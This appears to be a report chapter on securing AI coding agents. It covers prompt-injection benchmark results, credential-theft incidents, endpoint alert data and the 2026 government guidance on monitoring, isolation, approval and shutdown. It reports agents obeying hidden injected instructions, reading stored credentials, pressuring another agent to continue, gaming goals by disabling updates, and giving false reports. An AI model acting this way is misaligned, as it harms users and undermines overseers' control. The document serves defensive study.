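Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested how well 19 models resist prompt injection during long computer tasks, such as debugging and deploying software. They prepared 56 attacks, 11 of which were designed to leak data such as server keys and other credentials. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a sign of resistance.

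More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attackers hijacked GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary part of the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. At least three-quarters of its hijacked runs must therefore have also produced the work the user wanted, so a user who checks only that work could easily miss a hijack.

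The harness affects how often hijacking succeeds, as well as how often models refuse. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main test in a basic research harness, then replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in Claude Code or Codex, where only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked once.

Refusal tests don't measure this risk well. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) openly asked agents to pursue the harmful goals in their benchmark, and almost all refused. But when an honest user gave the agent a legitimate task and an attacker hid a harmful goal in the material or tools it used, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Across all the agents tested, the rate ranged from 17.7% to 55.7%.

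Newer models than these resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The remaining risk depends partly on how often an agent encounters an attack.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for instructions that agents can read but people can't see on the page. They found only 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items, and 19 of them tried to steal the agent's secrets. The researchers then replayed the attacks offline against five models. The attacks worked on only one, a small, fast model that followed 19% of them.

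These numbers are reassuring for an ordinary project, but the attackers didn't choose their targets at random. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to six prominent technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. More than half were addressed to a particular agent the project ran, such as one that sorts bug reports. The study also leaves out visible instructions and attacks hidden in source code, so it can't show how often an agent would encounter an attack like AI Now's.

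### Questions to ask about an agent's credentials

Since a company can't rule out theft or hijacking, it needs to know in advance how much damage either could do. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, examined five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly found the same weaknesses. Any program on the machine could read secrets, and safeguards ran inside the agent they were supposed to control. Agents had broader access than the task required and kept it for longer than necessary. Records didn't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's. These weaknesses suggest four questions for an assessment.

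**Which secrets can the tool read?** An assessor should count every secret the agent can reach, including those nobody meant it to use. In the Nx incident of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for them. Agents' configuration files may also contain secrets. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public GitHub files used to connect agents to other services, of which 2,117 still worked. The assessor should also check whether something outside the agent enforces the limits on what it can read, because a hijacked agent may be able to switch off its own safeguards.

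Giving credentials a short life limits how long a thief can use them. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. If it had expired after an hour, they would have needed a way to get another. Expiry doesn't help much against the fastest attacks, though. In another of the group's break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and Unit 42 saw stolen credentials in use within minutes. Attackers can also keep their access if a stolen credential lets them create others. The affiliates made new keys in victims' accounts so that they could get back in after the victims had replaced the original ones.

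An assessment should establish what each credential gives access to. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious message in a public code repository caused an agent to copy material from private repositories and publish it. The agent had a single token that covered every repository its user could open. Access can also extend to other companies' data. After breaking into one software provider, a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. For an AI key, the assessment should include how much money someone could spend with it and which models it can reach.

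Ganesan proposes storing keys in secure hardware and having a separate program use them on the agent's behalf, so that the agent can't reveal them. Nobody has fully built this design yet, and Ganesan acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still misuse any service it has permission to use. For example, an agent with permission to delete a database could do so without knowing the password.

If an agent uses a developer's personal token, the service's audit log records the agent's actions under the developer's name. An investigator can't tell from the log whether the developer, the agent or a thief was responsible. Giving each agent its own identity makes some thefts easier to notice, for example when an agent that runs only on the company's servers appears to log in from somewhere else. Separate identities don't reveal a hijack, because a hijacked agent acts under its usual name and from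 its usual machine.

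## What endpoint software sees when staff use coding agents

Many companies already have endpoint software on the laptops where their staff use coding agents. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, counts the resulting alerts. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells software that investigates security alerts automatically. Of about 16.9 million alerts that Intezer reviewed, about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI tools.

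| Category | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a detection rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Exposure | Unsafe use of an AI tool, with no attacker involved | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

Because Intezer rounded the shares, the number of attacks could be from 11 to 18. None came from an organisation's own agent. Fishbein's examples are mostly phishing emails that use familiar AI brands, such as a fake invitation to an OpenAI event and a demand for payment under a supposed contract with Anthropic. A company that had never installed a coding agent could receive the same emails, so these examples are poor evidence of the risk from coding agents.

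Intezer found no attacks by companies' own agents, which is reassuring, but Fishbein doesn't explain how it checked whether hidden instructions had influenced an agent. In one case, the Cursor editor copied a process's memory, a known way of stealing passwords. Fishbein thinks the agent was probably trying to fix a bug, but still groups the case with real attacks.

The study also leaves out anything that didn't raise an alert. If a hijacked agent copied files to a service that the company allows, it might not trigger any rule, and Intezer wouldn't have counted it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) similarly notes that attackers' own use of AI is often invisible in security data. The 0.02% is therefore a share of alerts, and a company can't use it as the probability that one of its agents will be hijacked.

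### How fast the alerts are growing

Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and also that they grew 18-fold in six months. The first figure means 7.85 times as many alerts, or about 67% growth a month over four months. The second is about 62% a month. They could both be correct if they cover different periods, for example if alerts rose about 2.3-fold in the two months before February.

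Fishbein doesn't give dates for the six-month period, but says that reporting was stable across regions from February to June. Some of the additional growth in the longer period may come from changes in reporting, so the 685% figure is the more reliable of the two.

The 685% increase is also ambiguous, because Fishbein applies it both to the number of AI-related alerts and to their share of all alerts. Those would grow at the same rate only if the total number of alerts stayed constant. If the total had doubled, for instance, that rise in AI-related alerts would have increased their share only about fourfold. Intezer was also adding customers during the study, and Fishbein doesn't say whether the figures account for that. AI-related alerts are clearly increasing from a low base, but a single company shouldn't expect its own to grow at the same rate.

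### Why alerting on everything or nothing fails

If analysts spent ten minutes on each of the 73,000 alerts, they would need about 12,000 hours, roughly a year's work for seven people, to find 15 attacks. An analyst who reviewed 1,000 of these alerts would have about an 82% chance of finding no attacks, and might stop looking carefully, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done after approving dozens of harmless prompts.

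Automatically closing every AI-related alert would be correct about 94% of the time, or 99.98% of the time if only attacks counted as worth investigating. But it would miss every attack and discard about 4,200 exposures.

A filter can do better than either, but how much better depends on how common its target is. A filter that catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would produce about 7,500 alerts if used to find exposures, and 54% of them would be genuine. The same filter would produce about 3,700 alerts if used to find attacks, but only 14 would be genuine, because attacks are nearly 300 times rarer than exposures.

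Intezer's automated system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to an analyst, escalated 5.4% to a person and flagged the rest for follow-up. It escalated about 300 fewer alerts than there were exposures and attacks, so at least that many genuine problems were not escalated, though the system may have flagged them for follow-up. It rated only 79.8% of the alerts benign, so it must have given a suspicious or malicious rating to at least 10,000 alerts that Intezer later called noise.

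Severity ratings were a poor guide too. One detection rule at a single customer produced 55% of all "critical" alerts. The rule flagged a standard Windows program as a sign of someone moving tools between machines, but a developer's coding agent was using the program to set up its working environment.

False alarms were a problem for security teams before coding agents arrived. Sophos' *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* cites a 2025 SANS survey in which 73% of security teams named false positives as their top detection problem. Ignoring low-severity alerts is also risky. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) cites an earlier Intezer study of 25 million alerts, which found that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents.

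That would make ordinary low-severity alerts almost 100 times more likely than AI-related ones to be real, but the comparison is unreliable because Schonberg also makes a different claim, that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts. If a company had 100 incidents and 10,000 low-severity alerts, about two of those alerts would be real under this second claim, and 190 under the first. Schonberg's estimate that a company with 450,000 alerts a year misses about 50 threats fits the second claim better. The article also promotes Intezer's product, which investigates every alert.

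### Why ordinary agent work resembles an intrusion

An intruder who has just broken into a computer usually opens a command shell (a program that runs typed commands), explores the system, searches for passwords and downloads tools. A coding agent may do all of this to fix a broken build. Many detection rules were written when few legitimate programs combined these actions.

Some false alarms start before the agent does any work. Fishbein found that the genuine, digitally signed installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop app set off a ransomware rule at several customers. In another case, a rule flagged a possible reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine, when Codex was only starting a Python program that communicated within the same computer. Across the noisiest rules for AI activity, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign.

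*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why better rules of the same kind may not solve this. It separates a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, such as its publisher and the service it contacts. Two programs that behave identically but have different identities are called behavioural twins. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both twins the same way. If one is an AI agent and the other is an ordinary script, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

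A test on a Windows laptop used 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads, including three scripts that behaved exactly like agents. One rule flagged any program, such as Python, that held an encrypted connection open and had started a command shell. It caught nine of the agents but also flagged those three scripts and a routine software installation. A broader version caught ten agents and raised the same four false alarms. On the laptop's real software, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

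Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Canale and Soulis caution that the test was small and that they had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing its earlier mistakes. They also scanned most agents within seconds of starting them, but in normal use the detector runs once an hour, so it would miss many short-lived agents.

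Knowing that a program is an agent doesn't show whether its work is harmless. A hijacked copy of Claude Code has the same publisher and contacts the same provider as an uncompromised one, and the two can also behave alike. Session logs and knowledge of what the project normally involves help to tell them apart.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Coding agents usually run under the developer's account, so endpoint software attributes their actions to the developer. Fishbein points out that if an employee said they knew nothing about a suspicious command, investigators used to have good reason to think someone had taken over the machine. Now the employee's own agent may have run the command.

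Endpoint software can help identify what caused an action by tracing which program started which. Elastic, which sells security software, publishes a rule that checks whether a process that triggered an endpoint alert was started, directly or indirectly, by an AI tool, and if so links the alert to that tool. This identifies many agent actions, even those run through a shell, but like AgentSight, it can miss programs that an agent schedules to run later.

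The agent can also supply its own records. Spencer Niemi of Elastic describes Claude Code telemetry that shows whether the user approved an action or the software did so automatically. An approval doesn't prove that the user understood the command, but the record gives investigators a better starting point than the account name.

Elastic built a similar record for Cursor after realising that it had given hundreds of developers an agent without recording what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a small script that now runs whenever Cursor uses a tool. In two months, the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, which surprised the company.

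These records let a security team compare an agent with its usual behaviour. Elastic found that agents constantly read project settings files, which often contain passwords, so an alert for every read would be useless. In its example, a machine normally has about four reads of credential files a day, so twenty in an hour, outside the current project, would be worth investigating.

Elastic chose not to record prompts, model responses or file contents. This made developers more willing to accept the monitoring, but it omits much of what makes full session logs useful. A developer with administrator rights can also switch the script off, and it doesn't cover someone using a personal Cursor account. Elastic therefore recommends keeping a separate inventory of installed agents, so the security team can spot machines that have Cursor but send no records.

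A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thinks it is "futile" to try to distinguish agents from people by technical traces, because both increasingly use the same devices and interfaces. The engineer recommends monitoring agents as if they were people and investigating unusual behaviour by either. That works for deciding whether to respond, since a stolen password is a problem whoever took it. Knowing who or what was responsible matters more afterwards, because the company may need to discipline an employee, change an agent's settings or look for an intruder.

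### Exposures with no attacker

The roughly 4,200 exposures in Intezer's data are conditions that would make a later attack easier or more damaging. The number of separate problems may be smaller, because a developer who starts an agent in an unsafe mode every morning might set off the same alert each time. Changing one setting could end all of those alerts.

The main exposure was agents running with permission prompts disabled. In Claude Code, this differs from auto mode, where a second model still reviews actions. Every instance Intezer examined was legitimate development work, but if an agent had encountered malicious code, no prompt would have paused it for approval. Fishbein notes that attackers had already exploited agents running this way in a publicly documented software supply chain attack.

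Agents running with prompts disabled were also the largest single source of false positives, so a company that silences those alerts to reduce noise may also hide the exposure. For example, a rule meant to detect ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to run malicious commands themselves, fired on these agents, but only 37% of its alerts were judged benign, a much lower share than for the other noisy rules.

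Controlling the setting directly makes more sense. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), an article promoting the security company Token Security, explains that administrators can distribute managed settings for Claude Code that override a user's own. Administrators can use these to prohibit the mode. This may annoy developers who rely on long unattended sessions, and approving every action by hand is still a weak safeguard.

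A separate program can check the agent's actions instead. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an open-source tool that compares each requested action with the company's rules, then allows it, denies it or asks the user. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, recommends starting in a mode that only records what the rules would have done. The company can then see which legitimate work the rules would have blocked.

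Intezer also found an AI code editor that had opened a tunnel from a developer's computer to the public internet. Developers use tunnels to show colleagues an unfinished application without changing the company's firewall. But a tunnel can let strangers reach the application, which may have weak passwords or real customer data because nobody expected outsiders to see it.

In another case, an agent that needed one access token, presumably to log in to a service for the user, copied every secret in the Mac's keychain to a temporary file. While the file existed, any other program that could read it would have had access to all the secrets. An alert for this action may well be a false positive for theft but still reveal something the company needs to fix.

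Endpoint software is much less useful for monitoring the access that employees grant to online AI services. Many of these services get that access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. An employee might click once to let a chatbot read their work email or files. Fishbein observed such grants to ChatGPT at several organisations and warns that a hidden instruction or a compromised AI account could expose the data.

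When an employee uses OAuth to grant one cloud service access to another, the laptop may record only a website visit. Data can later pass directly between the two services while the laptop is off. A low number of OAuth alerts from endpoints is therefore weak evidence that few grants exist. A security team has to look for grants in the company's identity system, check how much access each one gives and remove any that staff no longer need.

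### What Sophos blocked

Sophos published a smaller analysis in July 2026 of seven days of June data from Windows computers. It separated actions its software had blocked from those it had only recorded. It counted the machines affected, so one agent repeating an action hundreds of times wouldn't dominate the results.

Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity and execution (running programs or commands) for 28.8%. Among the silent records, evasion accounted for 38.5% and command-and-control traffic, which attackers use to direct infected machines, for 34.0%. These categories are the labels of the rules that fired, and they don't mean that the agents were evading anyone or taking orders from an attacker.

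The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt passwords and other login data saved in a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, triggered this rule by decrypting the data to control a browser. Sophos considers that almost certainly benign but still thinks blocking it was right. In another case, Claude Code closed the user's browser and ran a script that read the browser's saved credentials. With its permission prompts disabled, it also listed the credentials stored by Windows.

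Intezer and Sophos agree that agents trigger many alerts when no attacker is involved, but they judge some of that activity differently. Intezer classified alerts for credential theft as noise when it found a developer doing legitimate work. Sophos argues that reading stored passwords is risky whoever does it. If Intezer had applied that standard, some of its 94.1% might have counted as exposure instead of noise.

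Sophos' percentages don't show how much noise coding agents create, because Sophos doesn't give the total number of machines or alerts. It also describes the analysis as a "first-pass, short signal dump". Both Sophos and Intezer have products to sell. A large amount of noise supports Intezer's case for automated triage, while Sophos presents its results as evidence that its existing protections work. In October, Sophos released a product for finding AI tools and enforcing policies on them (Gibson, 2026, *Sophos launches AI Defense*). The two companies' examples are still useful because they observed similar behaviour separately, but customers should measure the rates on their own machines.

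### Which alerts to tune

Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others in place. Building on this, The Hacker News says a company can usually narrow alerts about execution but should keep those about access to stored credentials.

| Activity Sophos saw | Likely or possible reason | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Codex tried several ways to download Python after blocks | Installing a legitimate program | Allow a known agent to download from trusted sources |
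| An agent produced unusually formatted PowerShell commands | Automatically generated code | Refine the old rule, as Sophos has done |
| An agent decrypted saved browser credentials | Browser automation | Keep the alert or block, and find a safer way to log in |
| Cursor tried to add a script that runs when the computer starts | Unknown | Keep the block and investigate |

The Hacker News suggests limiting an exception by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download source. Relying on the process alone would be risky because an attacker who hijacks the agent would get the same exception. Requiring all three would leave more false alarms but make the exception harder to abuse.

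Keeping every credential alert isn't practical either. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule raises a high-severity alert when an AI tool opens a sensitive file, but agents in Elastic's own logs routinely read passwords in project settings. Claude Code also normally reads its own login token from the Mac keychain. A company could allow that read and set a baseline for access to settings files, while still alerting on bulk copying or access to the browser's saved passwords.

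Tuning has to continue after the first changes because agents and their add-ons update often, and an exception that was safe for one version may cover something new in the next. Before applying an exception, a security team can test it on past alerts to see whether it would have hidden any of the exposures already found. This test relies on the earlier investigations being correct. If someone wrongly closed an attack as noise, the test would treat hiding that attack as the right result.

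### Elastic's Mac with two explanations

In a July 2026 case, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac that had already been producing alerts for three days, including some about tunnel and VPN software. Two separate searches led Elastic to the computer, one starting from a website's reputation and the other from a group of endpoint alerts.

On 23 July, a Claude Code session with reduced permission prompts ran commands that logged in to an application through a public tunnel and retrieved spending and advertising figures. The session also opened another tunnel to the Mac and installed programs to restart the connection automatically and check every minute that it still worked. The login details were visible in the recorded commands.

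This activity could be an attacker using stolen credentials to collect business data and set up lasting remote access. It could equally be a developer who had asked Claude to make a local dashboard available remotely and keep it running. The tunnel services have legitimate uses, and the requests fit an ordinary business application. Some status messages were in Russian, which is weak evidence about who was responsible because many developers speak Russian.

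Elastic doesn't choose between the two explanations. An obvious next step would be to ask the developer, and the session log might show what they had requested. Even if the innocent explanation is right, a business application would be open to the internet and its password would be in the endpoint records. The company could close the tunnel and change the password before finding out who had asked for the tunnel.

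No single Elastic rule covered the whole sequence. One detected the program that restarted itself, others detected connections to suspicious web addresses, and a low-priority rule recorded that an AI tool had started other programs. Elastic recommends treating the low-priority alert as context until it appears alongside exposed credentials, a tunnel or a program that survives a restart. It advises against automatically closing those more serious alerts just because Claude or Cursor started the process. When the evidence supports two explanations, it recommends that analysts record both.

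## The 2026 government guidance on layered controls

Most of the controls that governments recommended in 2026 limit what an agent can do, whereas endpoint software reports what it has already done. The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, published it on 1 May with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

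The six agencies treat an AI agent as an IT system that belongs within an organisation's existing security programme. They also assume that any single control can fail, so they often recommend several against the same problem. An attacker or misbehaving agent that gets past one control should then face another.

### Five kinds of risk

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
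| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone else uses its identity | An attacker approves payments through a procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up | A compromised scheduling tool gives an attacker a way into billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" |
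| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept each other's false outputs, and one picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused a result | Several agents each handle part of a payment that turns out to be wrong |

The categories overlap. ASD's ACSC and its partners class the update agent as a behaviour risk, but it could delete the firewall logs only because it had broad write access and obeyed someone outside the privileged IT group. A clearer example of a behaviour risk is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal in a way the agent's owner didn't want.

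All five categories concern agents that an organisation runs itself, so they help little against an attacker who runs an agent elsewhere. Britain's NCSC addressed that threat in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

### The procurement agent

In the agencies' longest example of a privilege failure, an organisation has an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent using its own permissions, so the organisation finds out late.

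The agencies don't match their recommendations to the steps of this story, but at least one applies at each point:

| Point in the scenario | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| The agent gets broad access | Give it only the records and operations its task requires |
| The organisation checks permissions once, at deployment | Check authorisation at every request, and audit privileges regularly |
| Other agents trust its outputs | Authenticate messages between agents and check important outputs against other sources |
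| An attacker compromises a minor tool | Allow only approved tools and versions, verify them regularly and isolate the agent |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Require a person's approval and a temporary credential for high-impact actions |
| The logs look normal | Compare behaviour with a baseline, using monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent |

The approved list may not have stopped the attack, because the organisation had presumably accepted the tool before the attacker compromised it. Narrower access would have limited the damage, but an agent that handles purchase approvals needs some access to payments. Human approval therefore matters most at the fifth step, though it could fail if the attacker split a large payment into many too small to need approval.

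The scenario is invented, and the agencies give no measurements of how much any control reduces losses. A company can reasonably use the scenario to find gaps in a design, but not to decide which control is worth the most money.

### A separate identity for each agent

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. When an agent contacts a service or another agent, both sides prove their identity. The organisation keeps a registry of its agents and the roles they may perform, refuses access to any agent or key that isn't listed, and regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running. This comparison should reveal any agent that a developer set up for a trial and then forgot.

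Many coding agents don't work this way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post from the US standards agency, describes people handing their own passwords to agents, and organisations running agents under a user's local account. NIST recommends giving the agent its own credentials and linking those credentials to the person or system that operates it, so the organisation can still trace responsibility to someone.

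NIST accepts that this is harder outside a company. A shop that receives an order from a customer's agent doesn't control the agent's identity, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has given it their password. Work on credentials for such agents is at an early stage.

### Narrow access, checked at each action

Appendix A of the joint guidance, a list of prerequisites for organisations that plan to use agents, recommends limiting agents' access to specific resources, operations and time periods. It also recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. If part of a task needs wider access, the organisation grants it for that part and then withdraws it. For example, a procurement agent comparing two quotes might get permission to read the files containing those quotes for ten minutes, but not to make payments.

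NIST explains that ordinary API keys are poorly suited to this because a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. Newer methods can tie a token to a second secret that stays with its rightful holder, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. These methods help much less if the thief controls the agent's machine, because the second secret is available there too.

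Narrow permissions can still go out of date while an agent is working. In the agencies' customer support example, the agent relied on authorisation decisions it had stored at start-up, so it could still use sensitive account functions after an attacker had compromised one of its tools. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that checks the agent's identity and current permissions for each request, then allows or refuses the action. For privileged actions, the agent must also supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity. Agents may not change their own privileges, and any power one agent delegates to another must expire and be recorded.

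Such a check shows whether an action is permitted, but not whether it makes sense. A hijacked agent that is allowed to pay a supplier can still pay it for goods nobody ordered. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code. This would detect tampering with the program, but not prompt injection, which changes what the agent reads rather than its code.

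### Isolation and approved tools

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and controlling every handoff between agents. The NCSC gave more specific advice in August. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times and, where possible, to have network access only to approved destinations.

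The NCSC also grades isolation on two four-level scales. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external connection, with the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to an agent on dedicated hardware. A coding agent running directly on a developer's laptop is near the bottom of both scales unless someone has restricted it. A company that uses a model hosted by Anthropic or OpenAI can't reach the top of the network scale, because the agent has to contact the provider.

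A sandbox may have flaws, as OpenAI learned when its agents reached the internet through a shared package service. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) tells organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure and a monitored gateway for any network access an agent needs.

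Tools need their own controls because they send text back to the model, and that text can contain instructions. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and checking the responses tools return. They also warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a trusted tool. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they choose persuasively described tools more often, so the agencies want descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

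Data-loss prevention software, which scans for sensitive information leaving an organisation, adds another layer. The agencies recommend tuning it to agents' behaviour but don't explain how. That could be difficult for coding agents that use a hosted model, because they send source code outside the company as part of their normal work. Blocking all such transfers would stop the agent from working, so the rules would have to allow only some, based on the destination and the kind of data.

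### Human approval and its limits

The agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions qualify. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest both agreement among agents and a person's approval.

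Approval by other agents is the weaker part of this advice. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus between agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents pushed another agent that was hesitant to continue. Agents don't provide independent checks if they can influence each other, or if they share a model and therefore its mistakes.

Fatigue can weaken human approval, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggested. NIST compares this fatigue to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. In its May summary of the joint guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC warns that problems are also harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

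However, ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, points out that AISI's report on its July incident credits human review with limiting the damage. The maintainer who refused the agent's code was examining one proposed change, which is very different from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Human review seems to be a useful control when reviewers see few requests and have the time and knowledge to judge them.

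The agencies' advice is compatible with this, because it reserves approval for a minority of actions. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 2% are high-impact, a person has eight decisions to make. If every action needed approval, those eight would be easy to miss among the other 392. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", which are sets of actions that a person agrees to in advance. These reduce interruptions, but the person has to understand the whole plan, and something must stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

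The NCSC distinguishes three levels of human oversight. A human in the loop approves an action before the agent takes it, a human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does not review the action at all. Monitoring is less disruptive than prior approval, but an intervention may come too late if the agent can delete a database in one step. Prior approval is therefore more valuable for irreversible actions.

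### What to log

The joint guidance recommends that organisations monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, which requires much more than an ordinary endpoint record.

| What to record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| User prompts and current goals | What the agent was supposed to do, and whether its goal has drifted |
| Tool calls and the information each one returned | What the agent used, and where a bad instruction may have come from |
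| Changes to identities and privileges | Whether someone has impersonated an agent or its access has grown |
| Memory use, internal reasoning and decisions | Why the agent acted, at least by its own account |
| Messages between agents | Which agent introduced an error |
| Actions taken | Whether the agent did what it reported |

The NCSC adds records from outside the agent, including access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or concealed what they could do. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping, mainly because an investigator can compare it with the agent's actions.

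The agencies say agents should have no write access to the logs, so that neither they nor anyone who hijacks them can alter the record. Claude Code's ordinary session file on a laptop doesn't meet this standard. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In the update agent scenario, either measure would have protected the firewall logs from the insider.

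The agencies admit that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that it is hard to extract anything meaningful from them. Elastic's records of Cursor average roughly 200 events a day per machine, even without prompts, responses or file contents. The agencies recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but don't say which information is critical.

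A company could store less data by keeping records of tool calls and privilege changes for longer than full reasoning. It would then know what an agent did six months ago but might not know why, which is often harder to determine.

### When to restrict or stop an agent

The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols", rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Across the document, they name several signs that could serve as triggers:

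- behaviour that breaks a rule or departs from the agent's usual pattern
- a mismatch between what the agent says it intends and what it does
- an active goal that differs from the approved one
- unusual performance, which may mean that someone has compromised the agent
- a task that runs for too long or uses too many resources

The agencies set no thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own, which is difficult because ordinary coding work resembles an intrusion. If every anomaly removed all of an agent's permissions, developers would soon demand an exemption. Under the agencies' idea of graceful degradation, the agent can instead lose one permission, such as network access, and keep working with the rest while someone investigates. The agencies also suggest a trust score that falls after anomalous behaviour, so that an agent with a recent problem gets less freedom.

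In a serious incident, organisations need to stop the agent completely. The NCSC says they should always be able to "pull the plug" at once, and warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough. They may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model. For example, the agent might have started other programs that are still running.

The agencies recommend developing and testing procedures to detect a compromised agent, contain it and recover. They also recommend keeping earlier versions so that the organisation can return to one it trusts. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA added drills, severity scores and a way for outsiders to report an incident. A reporting channel is inexpensive and could save days when the victim of an agent's actions notices the problem before the organisation does.

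The guidance also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but they may not know which kind of incident they have during the first hour, so an organisation needs a response that works for both.

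### Testing agents and expanding their autonomy

The agencies recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different models, tools and resources, such as web search or code execution, and varying the timing and whether other agents are present. An agent that behaves well alone and offline may behave differently when it can search the web or take suggestions from another agent, so passing a test in one configuration is weak evidence that it would pass in another.

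To find out how capable an agent is, testers should give it several attempts, keep the best result, and allow it more computing power for reasoning. They should repeat the tests throughout development and base them on realistic threats, including unusual cases. Before deployment, red teams should look for loopholes in the agent's sandbox. They can also try chaos testing, deliberately breaking parts of the system to see how the agents respond. After deployment, the organisation should keep checking whether the agent can get around its monitors, filters and human approvals.

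Much of this guidance is for developers. A company that buys a coding agent can't repeat its maker's training or tests, but it can test its own configuration, which the maker has never seen, and ask which versions and settings the maker's results apply to.

The organisation then uses the test results to deploy the agent in stages. It starts with a small set of permitted actions, perhaps in a sandbox, then expands the agent's access and independence as it performs well and reduces them after failures. A procurement agent might first recommend suppliers, then draft orders, and only later place small ones. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch, before allowing agents to work overnight or at weekends.

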